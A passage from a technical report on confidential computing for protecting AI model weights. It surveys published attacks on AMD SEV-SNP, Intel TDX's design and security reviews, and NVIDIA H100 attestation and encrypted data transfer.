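Two related attacks exploit other weaknesses in the fabric. BreakFAST redirects the PSP's traffic into the part of the fabric that carries configuration settings, which gives the attacker control over other components on the chip. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) shows that a hypervisor can make the PSP bypass the main cores' caches without changing the routes. The PSP then works with old data from memory while the cores have newer values, which lets the attacker forge the guest context page. The attack requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS, and the researchers confirmed it on one Zen 4 processor, the EPYC 9124, and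 one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135.

*Mior* (2026), presented at the CCS security conference, describes another attack on the table's initialisation. The researchers believe that the PSP reads back what it has written, so discarding the writes alone would not work. Mior redirects both the writes and the reads to a device the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card, which could return the expected values. The PSP's checks passed, but it never initialised part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself.

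The results were much the same as for Fabricked. The researchers read and altered a confidential VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and made a malicious VM's reports describe a harmless image. Both worked with ciphertext hiding on. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable device. A cloud provider has all of these, but an intruder who has broken into the hypervisor may not. Some motherboards refuse to start a modified BIOS, which makes such attacks harder for outsiders. However, the motherboard's maker controls this protection, and large cloud providers often use boards of their own design.

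### Affected processors and fixes

The team tested Mior only on the Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but had no suitable system to test them on. Fabricked's researchers also tested only the EPYC 9135, so the evidence does not show that the older generations are safe.

AMD acknowledged Fabricked and Staleus as vulnerabilities and issued an advisory for Staleus. For Mior, it lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026. As of November, AMD planned to send server makers the corresponding platform firmware in December and release fixes for embedded processors later. Server owners then have to install a BIOS update from the maker.

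A tenant cannot install that update, and the operator who can may be the party the tenant is trying to keep out. Fabricked and Mior change what the PSP signs but do not provide the key for a newer version, so if AMD raises a security version number with the fix, a verifier can refuse every server whose report shows a lower number. The verifier should also check which version was running at launch, because an operator can update the firmware while a virtual machine is running, and the current number would not show that the machine started under the flawed version.

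Each fix may address only one weakness. The Mior team says its attack is unrelated to Fabricked's flaw and to the fix for it. According to the *Overview*, the fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components, with too many combinations to test exhaustively. The paper argues for redesigning the interconnect with confidential computing in mind.

Data can leak from a processor cache as well as from the fabric. Skyfall, made public in the same week as Mior, exploits data left in the cache when a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. The Hacker News reports that researchers from ETH Zurich and Google used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. AMD's microcode fix is also dated 12 August, and AMD planned to deliver the platform firmware in November.

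This record is hard to compare with Intel's. Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no equivalent of the PSP as its root of trust. Schlüter and colleagues considered looking for a counterpart to Fabricked on Intel processors, but gave up because Intel's checks on its interconnect are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published much of the code that made their analysis possible.

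## Intel TDX: trust domains and the quotes that describe them

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain, from much the same attackers as SEV-SNP does. TDX first appeared in some fourth-generation Xeon server processors and has been widely available since the fifth generation. A program called the TDX module, which runs on the main cores, does most of the sensitive work that AMD gives to a separate security processor.

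### A module between hypervisor and guest

Intel signs the TDX module, and the processor runs it in Secure Arbitration Mode (SEAM) from a reserved range of memory that the hypervisor cannot read. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intel TDX Demystified* that the hypervisor has to call the module to create, run or shut down a trust domain, and that the module checks each request before acting on it. When an interrupt stops a trust domain, the processor enters the module, which saves and clears the guest's registers before the hypervisor regains control.

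The module also manages the page table for the trust domain's private memory. This secure page table is encrypted with the trust domain's own key. The hypervisor keeps a second page table for shared memory, which the guest uses to exchange data with networks, disks and devices.

SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor edit a virtual machine's page table and relies on the Reverse Map Table to catch remapping like that used in the earlier attack on a web server. Under TDX, the hypervisor can change the secure page table only through a request to the module, which keeps its own record of which trust domain owns each physical page.

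TDX encrypts each trust domain's memory with a random key that never leaves the memory-encryption hardware, much as AMD's processors do. A hypervisor that tries to read private memory gets zeros rather than ciphertext, which SEV-SNP hides only as an option. An attached GPU cannot access private memory either, unless the server supports TDX Connect, Intel's extension for admitting devices to a trust domain.

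Two Intel-signed loaders install the module when the server starts. Another Intel program, MCHECK, checks that the BIOS has configured the platform safely. Intel has published the source code of the module and its loaders, but it delivers MCHECK in encrypted form. Cheng and colleagues point out that tenants still have to trust that the code Intel signed matches the code it published.

### Logical and cryptographic integrity

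Encryption does not stop an attacker from overwriting memory with garbage or old data. TDX has two modes for detecting this.

In logical integrity mode, the memory stores one ownership bit with every 64 bytes of data. The processor sets the bit when a trust domain writes to its private memory, and clears it when the hypervisor or a device writes there. If the trust domain later reads data whose bit is clear, the processor raises an error and the module shuts the trust domain down. This mode detects overwriting by software, but not changes made directly in the memory chips, such as those caused by Rowhammer, an attack in which software accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

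Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit authentication code, a checksum that the processor computes with a secret key. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million (2²⁸) chance of matching the code, so this mode detects Rowhammer and most direct changes to memory. Neither mode stops a physical attacker from saving data with its code and later restoring both to the same address. The restored code is still valid because its calculation doesn't account for how recent the data is.

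In *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) judged that logical integrity is strong enough against Rowhammer when memory has error correction that the host cannot switch off. They found a flaw that threatened this condition, and Intel fixed it before release.

They also report that Intel, in its white paper on TDX, promised protection against some physical attacks, including reading memory and altering its traffic, but not against replay. ANSSI found less protection promised in the vendors' security targets in 2025. A tenant should not rely on Intel's broader promise, since researchers have stolen attestation keys by tapping the memory bus.

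### Building a trust domain

The hypervisor builds a trust domain through a series of calls to the module:

1. It asks for a new trust domain and picks an unused key number. The module has the processor generate a key for that number.
2. It supplies memory for the trust domain's control structures, along with settings such as whether to allow debugging or migration to another server.
3. It adds the initial memory one page at a time. For each page, the module extends a register called MRTD (Measurement of Trust Domain) with a hash of the text "MEM.PAGE.ADD" and the page's address in the guest.
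4. It asks the module to measure each page's contents in blocks of 256 bytes, or 16 blocks for a 4-kilobyte page. For each block, the module extends MRTD with a hash of the text "MR.EXTEND" and the block's address, then with a hash of the block's contents.
5. It asks the module to finalise the measurement. The module accepts no more changes to MRTD, and the trust domain can start.

MRTD is the launch measurement. Because it includes addresses, it changes if the host loads the correct code at the wrong address. It does not cover the control structures, so a verifier has to check the trust domain's settings separately and, as with SEV-SNP, reject any production machine that allows debugging.

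The initial pages usually contain only the virtual firmware. Each trust domain has four run-time measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, for measuring the software that loads later. They start at zero and follow a TPM's extend rule, using SHA-384.

The guest's own software supplies these values, so they are only as reliable as the code that ran earlier. The module computes MRTD before any guest code runs, so the guest cannot falsify the start of the chain.

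### A tenant's image, register by register

Suppose the company with the language model builds an image from virtual firmware, a Linux kernel and a container holding the program that answers prompts. The firmware records its configuration in RTMR0, then records the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up options in RTMR1. A small program that the company added to the initial file system hashes the container before starting it and extends RTMR2 with the hash, c. If nothing else uses that register, its final value is SHA-384(0 || c).

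The company can calculate the expected values in advance and give them to the verifier as reference values. The verifier would then notice some changes but not others:

| Change | Where it appears in the evidence |
|---|---|
| The host supplies different virtual firmware | MRTD |
| The host changes the firmware's configuration | RTMR0 |
| The host starts an older kernel or adds a start-up option | RTMR1 |
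| Someone replaces the container | RTMR2 |
| The host launches the image with debugging allowed | The settings, but none of the registers |
| The program downloads different weights after it starts | Nowhere, unless the program records them |
| An intruder alters the running program in memory | Nowhere |

Checking only the RTMRs is unsafe, because malicious firmware could start a different kernel and record the approved kernel's hash in RTMR1. A verifier that also checks MRTD would detect the attack, because the TDX module measures the firmware there.

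*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, tested how many of these values a tenant can reproduce. The researchers matched RTMR1 exactly using an Ubuntu 24.04 image. They could reproduce MRTD with a tool from Google, although they could not inspect part of the firmware's source code. They did not calculate RTMR0 in advance because run-time events make it harder to predict. RTMR2 stayed at zero because nothing in their setup extended it. A tenant who wants the evidence to include the container has to add that step, as the company did in the example.

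### From local report to quote

The TDX module produces a local report but cannot sign it in a form that outsiders can check, so other software on the server turns the report into a signed quote. That software runs in enclaves, which are areas of memory that Intel's older SGX technology protects.

1. After receiving the verifier's nonce, software in the trust domain asks the module for a report and supplies 64 bytes of report data, used as under SEV-SNP.
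2. The processor assembles a report containing MRTD, the RTMRs, the settings, the report data, and the module's measurement and version. It adds an authentication code made with a key that only the processor has, so the report can be checked only on the same machine.
3. The trust domain passes the report to the quoting enclave, an Intel-signed SGX program on the host. This enclave has the processor check the authentication code, then signs the report with its attestation key. The signed result is the quote.
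4. The verifier also needs evidence that the attestation key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave. A second SGX enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, provides this by signing the public part of the key with the machine's provisioning certification key (PCK).
5. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK when the server's operator registers the machine. The verifier can get this certificate from Intel or from a local cache, and follow the chain to Intel's root certificate.

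The verifier checks the signatures, the revocation lists, the nonce and the measurements. It also checks whether the machine has the latest security fixes by comparing the security version numbers in the quote with the current versions Intel publishes. These numbers cover the processor's microcode, the loader and the TDX module. If the operator has updated the module since the server was last powered on, the quote also includes the module's previous version number.

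The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that a user has to trust. After a serious flaw, Intel can carry out what it calls a TCB recovery, which makes machines with old versions of these components show up as out of date during attestation. As with AMD's version numbers, this helps only if the verifier rejects out-of-date machines.

A TDX user has to trust SGX even without running any SGX programs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the root of trust for TDX attestation as a combination of SGX enclaves, the PCK and Intel's certificate service. SGX attestation uses the same keys. Someone who steals one machine's PCK can certify their own attestation key, then use any computer to sign false quotes for both SGX and TDX. These quotes can contain any MRTD the thief chooses, and they will pass verification until Intel revokes the PCK.

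### What reviewers found in the code

Intel has let outside security teams examine TDX, sometimes before release. Aktas and colleagues at Google spent nine months reviewing version 1.0 and considered 81 possible lines of attack. They confirmed ten security issues and suggested five further changes. The worst issue, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, was in the first loader. The loader mishandled interrupts when leaving its privileged mode, which would have let an attacker run code in that mode and compromise every trust domain on the server. Intel fixed nine issues in the code and addressed the tenth by changing its instructions to BIOS developers. Only two of the ten were memory-safety errors, and most were logic errors, which a safer programming language would not have prevented.

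TDX 1.5 added live migration, which moves a running trust domain to another server. A special trust domain, the migration TD, negotiates encryption keys with its counterpart on the destination server. The TDX modules on the two servers use those keys to export and import the guest's state.

Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, found six vulnerabilities in this version, four of them in migration. One let a host forge attestation without stealing a key, because the exported state included the data from which the module builds its reports. A host could create a malicious trust domain with a malicious migration TD, which would give the host the encryption keys. It could then export the trust domain, replace its measurements with those of a victim's image, and re-import it on the same server. The quote would carry a genuine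 signature but a false MRTD, much as Fabricked produced genuine AMD reports with false measurements.

The forgery could even imitate a trust domain that did not allow migration, because the import function did not check whether migration was allowed. Intel added that check. It also stopped migration from changing the field that identifies the attached migration TD, so a verifier can now detect when the wrong migration TD is attached.

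Another of the six let the host take over the TDX module. The host could set up a debuggable trust domain so that the processor's tracing feature switched on too early, while the module was still running. The processor would then write its log over the module's memory. Intel fixed this by preventing the host from changing the relevant setting.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), Google's second review, found five more vulnerabilities in version 1.5 of the TDX module. Four could leak some of the module's memory. The fifth exposed everything in a trust domain that allowed migration. A hostile destination server could interrupt the import and call the function that normally initialises a new trust domain, with debugging enabled and a deliberately invalid setting. The module switched debugging on before the call failed.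 When the import resumed, the server could obtain the key to the trust domain's migrated data.

Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks ordinary initialisation after an import begins. All five fixes are in module versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements from the same review. The review combined manual work with AI tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

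Seven of the eleven vulnerabilities in the last two reviews involved migration or the attachment of migration TDs. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, and each new feature gives a hostile host more calls to combine in unexpected ways. A tenant who does not need migration can require a quote showing that it is off. Swidowski and colleagues recommend doing this until the fix is fully deployed, and adopting a careful migration policy afterwards.

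None of the three reviews examined the source code of MCHECK or the SGX enclaves that sign quotes. This matters because Fabricked succeeded on AMD processors partly because a check on the BIOS's settings was missing, and MCHECK performs such checks for Intel. Few people outside Intel can say whether MCHECK has a similar flaw.

### Formal analyses and side channels

Formal analysis can find flaws in the attestation protocol that a code review would miss. *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification*, which presents an early model, found subtle discrepancies in Intel's specifications. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues later added the initialisation phase, in which the quoting enclave gets its key certified. They found that an attacker who controls everything outside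 the list of trusted components in Intel's white paper could alter or replay the evidence and learn secret keys.

The fault was in Intel's list of trusted components. According to Sardar's 2024 presentation of the results, all three properties held once the researchers used their own list, and Intel corrected its white paper. A fourth property, authentication of the attester, failed under both lists, so a valid quote may still come from the wrong machine.

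These proofs cover the protocol, not memory isolation. A host that cannot read a trust domain's data can still observe some of its behaviour. Aktas and colleagues describe a decryption routine that runs code on one page when a bit of the secret key is 0 and on another page when it is 1. The hypervisor can make both pages temporarily unavailable and detect which one the guest tries to access, which reveals the bit.

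Researchers have since applied side channels to realistic workloads. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to a paper from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, which reports that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from caches and timing. Intel says software inside the trust domain can prevent this by following the company's side-channel guidance. Tenants must therefore do the work, although many chose confidential VMs so they could run existing software unchanged.

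### TDX and SEV-SNP compared

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Main trusted software | Firmware on a separate security processor | Signed module on the main cores |
| Defence against remapping | Hardware checks the hypervisor's page table against the Reverse Map Table | The module controls the secure page table |
| Hypervisor's view of private memory | Ciphertext, unless ciphertext hiding is on | Zeros |
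| Launch measurement | One, usually of the virtual firmware | MRTD, usually of the virtual firmware |
| Later software | Needs measured hashes or a virtual TPM | Four RTMRs, which the guest extends |
| Signer of the evidence | Security processor | SGX quoting enclave |
| Evidence of patches | Version numbers in the report, and a signing key that depends on them | Version numbers in the quote, compared with Intel's published status |
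| Record of work done | None | None |

TDX gives a verifier more direct evidence about software loaded after launch than SEV-SNP does, and it hides more from the hypervisor by default, but the tenant has to trust a large module and a second enclave technology. The published flaws do not show which design is safer, because reviewers of TDX mostly read source code with Intel's help, while the recent attacks on AMD targeted the hardware's internal connections.

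TDX also restricts the host's view of the processor's energy use and performance counters, which has the same drawback for an inspector as switching off power measurement under SEV-SNP.

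## The NVIDIA H100's boot chain and attestation report

The signed reports from AMD and Intel processors describe a confidential VM and the processor it runs on, but not an attached GPU, which has its own memory, several small processors and firmware that the host can replace. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a hostile host may install different firmware on the GPU, move it from one confidential VM to another, or detach and reattach it. The company therefore wants evidence that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware before the VM sends it the weights. The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU to produce such evidence as part of a confidential-computing mode.

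### CC mode and its dependence on the processor

CC mode requires a confidential virtual machine (VM) on the CPU. The GPU's driver runs in that VM and holds the keys that protect the link to the GPU, and the weights pass through the VM's memory on their way to the GPU. In an ordinary VM, the host could copy the keys or the weights from memory, and the GPU's protections would not prevent it.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. It recommends, but does not require, SEV-SNP, the version that protects against memory tampering. A tenant would do better to insist on SEV-SNP, because earlier versions are vulnerable to remapping attacks.

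The GPU has three mode settings:

- **Off:** The GPU works as an ordinary one, and the host's administrators can read and change its memory.
- **On:** The GPU encrypts its traffic with the virtual machine and blocks the host from its protected memory.
- **Developer tools:** The encryption stays on, but the performance counters, which the "on" setting disables, work again so that programmers can tune their code.

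The server's operator chooses the setting with a tool on the host or through the server's management controller. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that such a setting has two values, one active now and one stored for the next start. If an operator changes the stored value from "on" to "off", the GPU stays in CC mode until it resets. According to NVIDIA's patents, the reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it. An operator therefore shouldn't be able to read a tenant's leftover data by switching off the protections.

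### From power-on to a working GPU

NVIDIA's public documents show the H100's security processors in diagrams but explain little about how they work together. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the boot sequence on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, with one GPU attached to a confidential VM. They added tracing code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They took the processors' startup order from an NVIDIA engineer's answer in a thread about the chip's root of trust on the company's developer forum.

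1. Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that starts first. It controls the board's flash memory and checks the firmware of the next processor in the chain.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is inside the GPU and starts from read-only memory as soon as the GPU has power. Its read-only code checks the same firmware, so a board with the external controller checks it twice.
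3. The driver in the virtual machine then sends the FSP the address of a further piece of firmware, along with its hash, a signature and a public key. The FSP copies this firmware into the GPU, checks the signature and lets it run.
4. That firmware loads and checks the main management program, which runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP). The GSP manages the GPU's resources and uses SPDM to agree session keys with the driver.
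5. The GSP starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which decrypts and checks data arriving from the virtual machine.

Because the driver supplies the public key, a hostile driver could substitute its own key and a matching signature. The chip must therefore also check that the key belongs to NVIDIA, presumably against a value fixed in the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

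Part of the GPU's firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash on the board. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so updating the driver in the virtual machine can also change what runs inside the GPU. The attestation report has to cover both the VBIOS and the GSP's firmware.

Some of this account is better supported than the rest:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| The FSP starts from read-only memory and checks the GSP's first firmware | Linux documentation and driver code |
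| The GSP agrees session keys with the driver | Driver code |
| The GSP starts SEC2 | The NVIDIA engineer's answer. The handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it |
| SEC2 sets up the protected memory and CC mode | NVIDIA's patents. A 2023 NVIDIA talk gives this job to the FSP |
| SEC2 produces the attestation report | NVIDIA's patents. The talk names the FSP, and the engineer says a part of the GSP's firmware signs it |

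Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 does these jobs, because the tenant has to trust both. That is reasonable for a tenant deciding whether to use an H100, but a researcher looking for flaws needs to know which processor can use the signing key, since a bug in that processor could let an attacker forge reports. The certificates are some evidence for the engineer's account, because the one that identifies the device corresponds to the GSP's read-only boot code.

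The boot sequence may also change between generations. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, SEC2 started the chain. According to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 has no part in starting the GSP on Hopper or Blackwell, but Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that SEC2 can start it on Blackwell.

### The device's keys and certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key (DIK) into fuses in the chip. Each GPU has a different DIK, and nobody can change it afterwards. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the Attestation Key (AK), which it derives from a fused secret s and measurements m of its firmware:

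AK = Derive(s, m)

Changing the firmware changes m and therefore the AK. AMD's signing key also depends on the firmware, but through version numbers rather than hashes of the code.

The DIK signs a certificate for the AK, and the verifier checks that this certificate and the report identify the same firmware. As with AMD's versioned keys, an AK stolen through a flawed firmware release is useless against a verifier that rejects that release. But an attacker who stole the DIK could certify their own AK for any firmware, and the forged reports would pass until NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate.

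Gu and colleagues found five certificates in the chain. The attestation certificate contains the public part of the AK, and the device identity certificate contains the public part of the DIK. The provisioner certificate is next, and its key signs the device identity certificates. A model certificate and then NVIDIA's root certificate are above it. The GPU supplies the first two certificates and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the one it receives and uses its own copy.

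### Checking a report

The verifier begins with a fresh nonce and the certificate chain. It checks each signature, then queries NVIDIA's online status service to see whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The service signs its response and includes a separate nonce, so an attacker cannot replay a response from before a revocation.

Next the verifier requests the report, which NVIDIA defines as the signed reply to a standard SPDM request for measurements. The report contains a block of data with the driver and VBIOS versions, and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some firmware or configuration. The verifier checks the nonce and the signature and reads both version numbers.

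The verifier uses those numbers to download the reference values. NVIDIA publishes them in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for each driver release and one for each VBIOS release. For example, the IETF's wiki lists a manifest named NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, where GH100 is the chip in the H100 and 535.104.05 is the driver version. Each manifest has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks against another root certificate that it stores locally. The two manifests together provide the values for the 64 records, and the verifier confirms that they don't both provide values for the same record. It then compares each measurement with the accepted values and fails the whole report if any measurement doesn't match.

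A tenant can run these checks inside the confidential VM with a local verifier or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. The local verifier is convenient for the tenant's own software, but an outsider who doesn't know what else is running in the VM has little reason to trust its result, because a malicious program there could falsely report success. The outsider can either obtain the GPU's signed evidence and check it independently, or use the CPU's attestation report to confirm that the VM contains an unmodified verifier.

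A GPU in CC mode will not run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, until software in the virtual machine marks it as ready. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs may run only after attestation has succeeded. In NVIDIA's current software kit, however, the user or a management program marks the GPU as ready with a separate command that doesn't take the attestation result as an input. A GPU can therefore run programs even if nobody has checked its report. The tenant has to make sure that the measured start-up software runs the verifier before that command and stops if verification fails.

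### A report that passes and one that fails

*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026), a Google Cloud user's bug report, describes an H100 that passed attestation on 1 March 2026 after a fresh start. The GPU had driver 580.126.09 and VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.01, and was attached to an Intel trust domain.

For the failure, take the old VBIOS in the forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*. Two users had H100s with version 96.00.30.00.01, while NVIDIA's deployment guide required at least 96.00.68.00.00. Suppose that such a GPU produces a properly signed report anyway, and that NVIDIA has not published a manifest for its VBIOS:

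| Check | VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.01 | VBIOS 96.00.30.00.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates valid and not revoked | Yes | Yes |
| Nonce matches | Yes | Yes |
| Report's signature valid | Yes | Yes |
| Driver manifest found and valid | Yes | Yes |
| VBIOS manifest found and valid | Yes | No |
| All measurements match | Yes | Cannot be checked |
| Overall result | Pass | Fail |

The second GPU is genuine and its report is authentic, but the verifier has no reference values for its firmware. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* calls this a failed RIM lookup and tells users not to use that firmware version. If the old firmware reported a newer version number, the verifier would find a manifest, but the measurements would not match it. The tenant cannot fix either problem, because the update has to come through the server's vendor and operator. At least one of the two users in the thread got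 the new VBIOS from their vendor.

A GPU can pass attestation with firmware that is neither the newest nor currently recommended by NVIDIA. NVIDIA's notes for a 580-series release list 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum VBIOS for an H100 in single-GPU CC mode. The version numbers are hexadecimal, so the CF version that passed on Google Cloud is older. A tenant who wants a particular security fix should therefore set a minimum version as well as requiring a pass.

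NVIDIA can withdraw support for a release by revoking its manifest's certificate. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported versions and the status of their manifests, which can be "CERTHOLD", a form of revocation that normally means suspension. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines the fields in the verifier's output, includes a warning for this status. A relying party that receives the warning has to decide whether to keep using the GPU.

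An attestation report can fail without an attack. The H100 in lripoll96's bug report failed attestation on 19 February and again on 2 March, both times after the virtual machine rebooted. The certificates, signature, nonce and manifests were all valid, but record 9 did not match. Stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again fixed the February failure. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch as a known issue and recommends the same workaround.

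NVIDIA caused other false alarms by repairing GPUs. It permanently disabled faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses, which changed the measurements. NVIDIA warns that these GPUs can fail attestation with drivers older than 550.127.05, because those drivers' manifests do not include the new values.

False alarms weaken attestation because staff who see harmless mismatches every week may start to ignore all of them, including any caused by tampered firmware. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide advises users who get a mismatch to reset the device, reload the driver and try again. If the failure persists, the guide advises them to stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner, whom a confidential-computing customer may not trust.

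In the Google Cloud report, the fields for secure boot and debugging were both empty because of a known bug. A verifier should treat missing values like these with care. If it treated an empty debugging field as "disabled", it would accept the GPU without evidence that debugging was disabled.

### What the GPU's report says about the workload

The fields in *GPU Claims* cover the hardware model, a device identifier, the firmware and driver versions, and the results of the checks. No field identifies the AI model, the process using the GPU, or the GPU kernels (the programs that run on its cores). An H100 would produce the same measurements for a chatbot as for a training run if the firmware and settings were the same.

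The report doesn't establish which driver is controlling the GPU, despite the "driver" manifest. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system. According to the reply, the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly.

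This is a serious gap for the company with the weights, because the kernel driver negotiates the session keys. A malicious driver could copy those keys into memory the host can read, letting the host decrypt the traffic. The GPU's report would still pass, because the GPU would be genuine and its firmware would match the manifests.

Google Cloud recommends secure boot, which lets the virtual machine load only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. This stops an unsigned driver like the one in the forum thread, but it does not show an outsider which signed driver is running. To show that, the company needs the processor's report and a measured guest image.

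Suppose the company builds an image containing the operating system, the NVIDIA driver, the verifier and the program that answers prompts. It uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes, and puts the top hash in the kernel's start-up options. Under TDX, the virtual firmware records those options in RTMR1. If the host replaces the driver on the disk, the changed blocks no longer match the top hash and attempts to read them fail. If the host also changes the top hash, RTMR1 changes and the company's verifier rejects the machine. SEV-SNP can provide the same protection if the launch measurement includes the kernel and its options.

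With both reports, the company can answer more of its questions:

| Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| Is the GPU a genuine H100? | GPU's report |
| Which firmware is the GPU running? | GPU's report |
| Which driver controls the GPU? | Measured guest image |
| Which program was installed to use the GPU? | Measured guest image |
| Which weights did the program load? | Neither, unless measured software checks or records them |
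| Which GPU kernels ran, and for how long? | Neither |

The company could learn which weights were in use by writing the program to accept only a weights file with a particular hash. Anyone who knows the program's measurement and has read its code can then work out which weights it loaded. This also works for GPU kernels if the program contains a fixed set and cannot accept others. But many AI programs compile kernels as they run, and a program that lets users submit code could run almost anything without changing either report.

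A verifier that combines the reports also assumes that they describe the same machine, but an attacker may be able to present a valid GPU report from another one.

### Reliance on NVIDIA

NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, certifies its keys, publishes its reference values and runs the verification and revocation services. A tenant can fairly easily do the verification itself, because the local verifier is open source and Google has published its own verification tool. In the architecture that Intel describes for TDX with an H100, Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's remote service are separate verifiers, so a failure at one need not affect the other, but NVIDIA still verifies its own GPU.

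A tenant who runs the verifier still needs NVIDIA's manifests and revocation data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of both on the customer's premises and can serve sites with no internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. They then don't have to contact NVIDIA at each check, but the data still comes from NVIDIA.

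The reference values are the hardest part to replace. Most of the GPU's firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot build it from source and calculate the expected hashes themselves. They also often cannot tell what a hash represents. When record 9 failed, lripoll96 had to ask what it measured, because the verifier's output labelled it only "Firmware". Intel's TDX module is easier to examine because its source code is public.

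If NVIDIA signed a malicious firmware release, whether under pressure or because an attacker had gained access to its signing systems, it could also publish a matching manifest. Every verifier that relied on the manifest, including those run by tenants and cloud providers, would then accept the release. NVIDIA can also make a sound GPU fail attestation by revoking its certificate.

This reliance on NVIDIA matters more to governments that want to use these reports to check each other's AI development than to commercial customers, who have to trust NVIDIA's chip anyway. A government that suspects NVIDIA of cooperating with a rival gains little from running its own verifier, because the report's signature and the reference values both depend on NVIDIA.

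## How the H100 isolates data in confidential mode

Once the company's verifier has accepted both reports, the confidential VM receives the model key and decrypts the weights. It then has to send them to the GPU through memory and wiring that the host controls. The processor prevents devices from accessing the VM's private memory, and CC mode blocks the host from most of the GPU's memory. The VM and the GPU therefore exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of shared, unprotected memory that the host can also access, and they encrypt everything they put there.

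### A tensor's route to the GPU and back

AI programs store weights and intermediate results as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Suppose one of the company's weight tensors has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes per number, or about 34 megabytes in all. According to NVIDIA's descriptions, it travels as follows:

1. The program in the confidential VM asks CUDA to copy the tensor to the GPU.
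2. NVIDIA's driver software in the VM encrypts the tensor and writes the result to the bounce buffer. The host can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext.
3. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data without using the main cores, fetches the ciphertext over PCI Express, the connection between the processor and the GPU. It checks that nobody has altered the data, and decrypts it.
4. The copy engine writes the tensor to the Compute Protected Region (CPR), the part of the GPU's memory that the host cannot access. The cores then compute with the unencrypted numbers at full speed.
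5. When the program asks for a result, a copy engine encrypts it with a different key and writes it to the bounce buffer. The driver checks it and decrypts it into the VM's private memory.

NVIDIA says that GPU kernels and the commands that launch them are also encrypted when they cross the bus. The host can still see when data crosses and roughly how much, because encryption does not hide a message's length. The slowdown can be modest. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured 4–8% lower throughput for language models on H100s in CC mode.

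Newer hardware may not need the bounce buffer. TDISP and IDE are PCI Express standards that admit a device to a TEE and encrypt the link to it, so the device can access private memory directly. NVIDIA plans to support this on Blackwell GPUs with compatible processors, but Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for driver 590, which say that both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers.

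### How the link detects tampering and replay

The driver and the GPU encrypt with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key. AES is a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time, and GCM is a method for applying it to longer messages. Each message needs an initialisation vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. The sender encrypts the message's i-th block, P_i, as

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV || i + 1)

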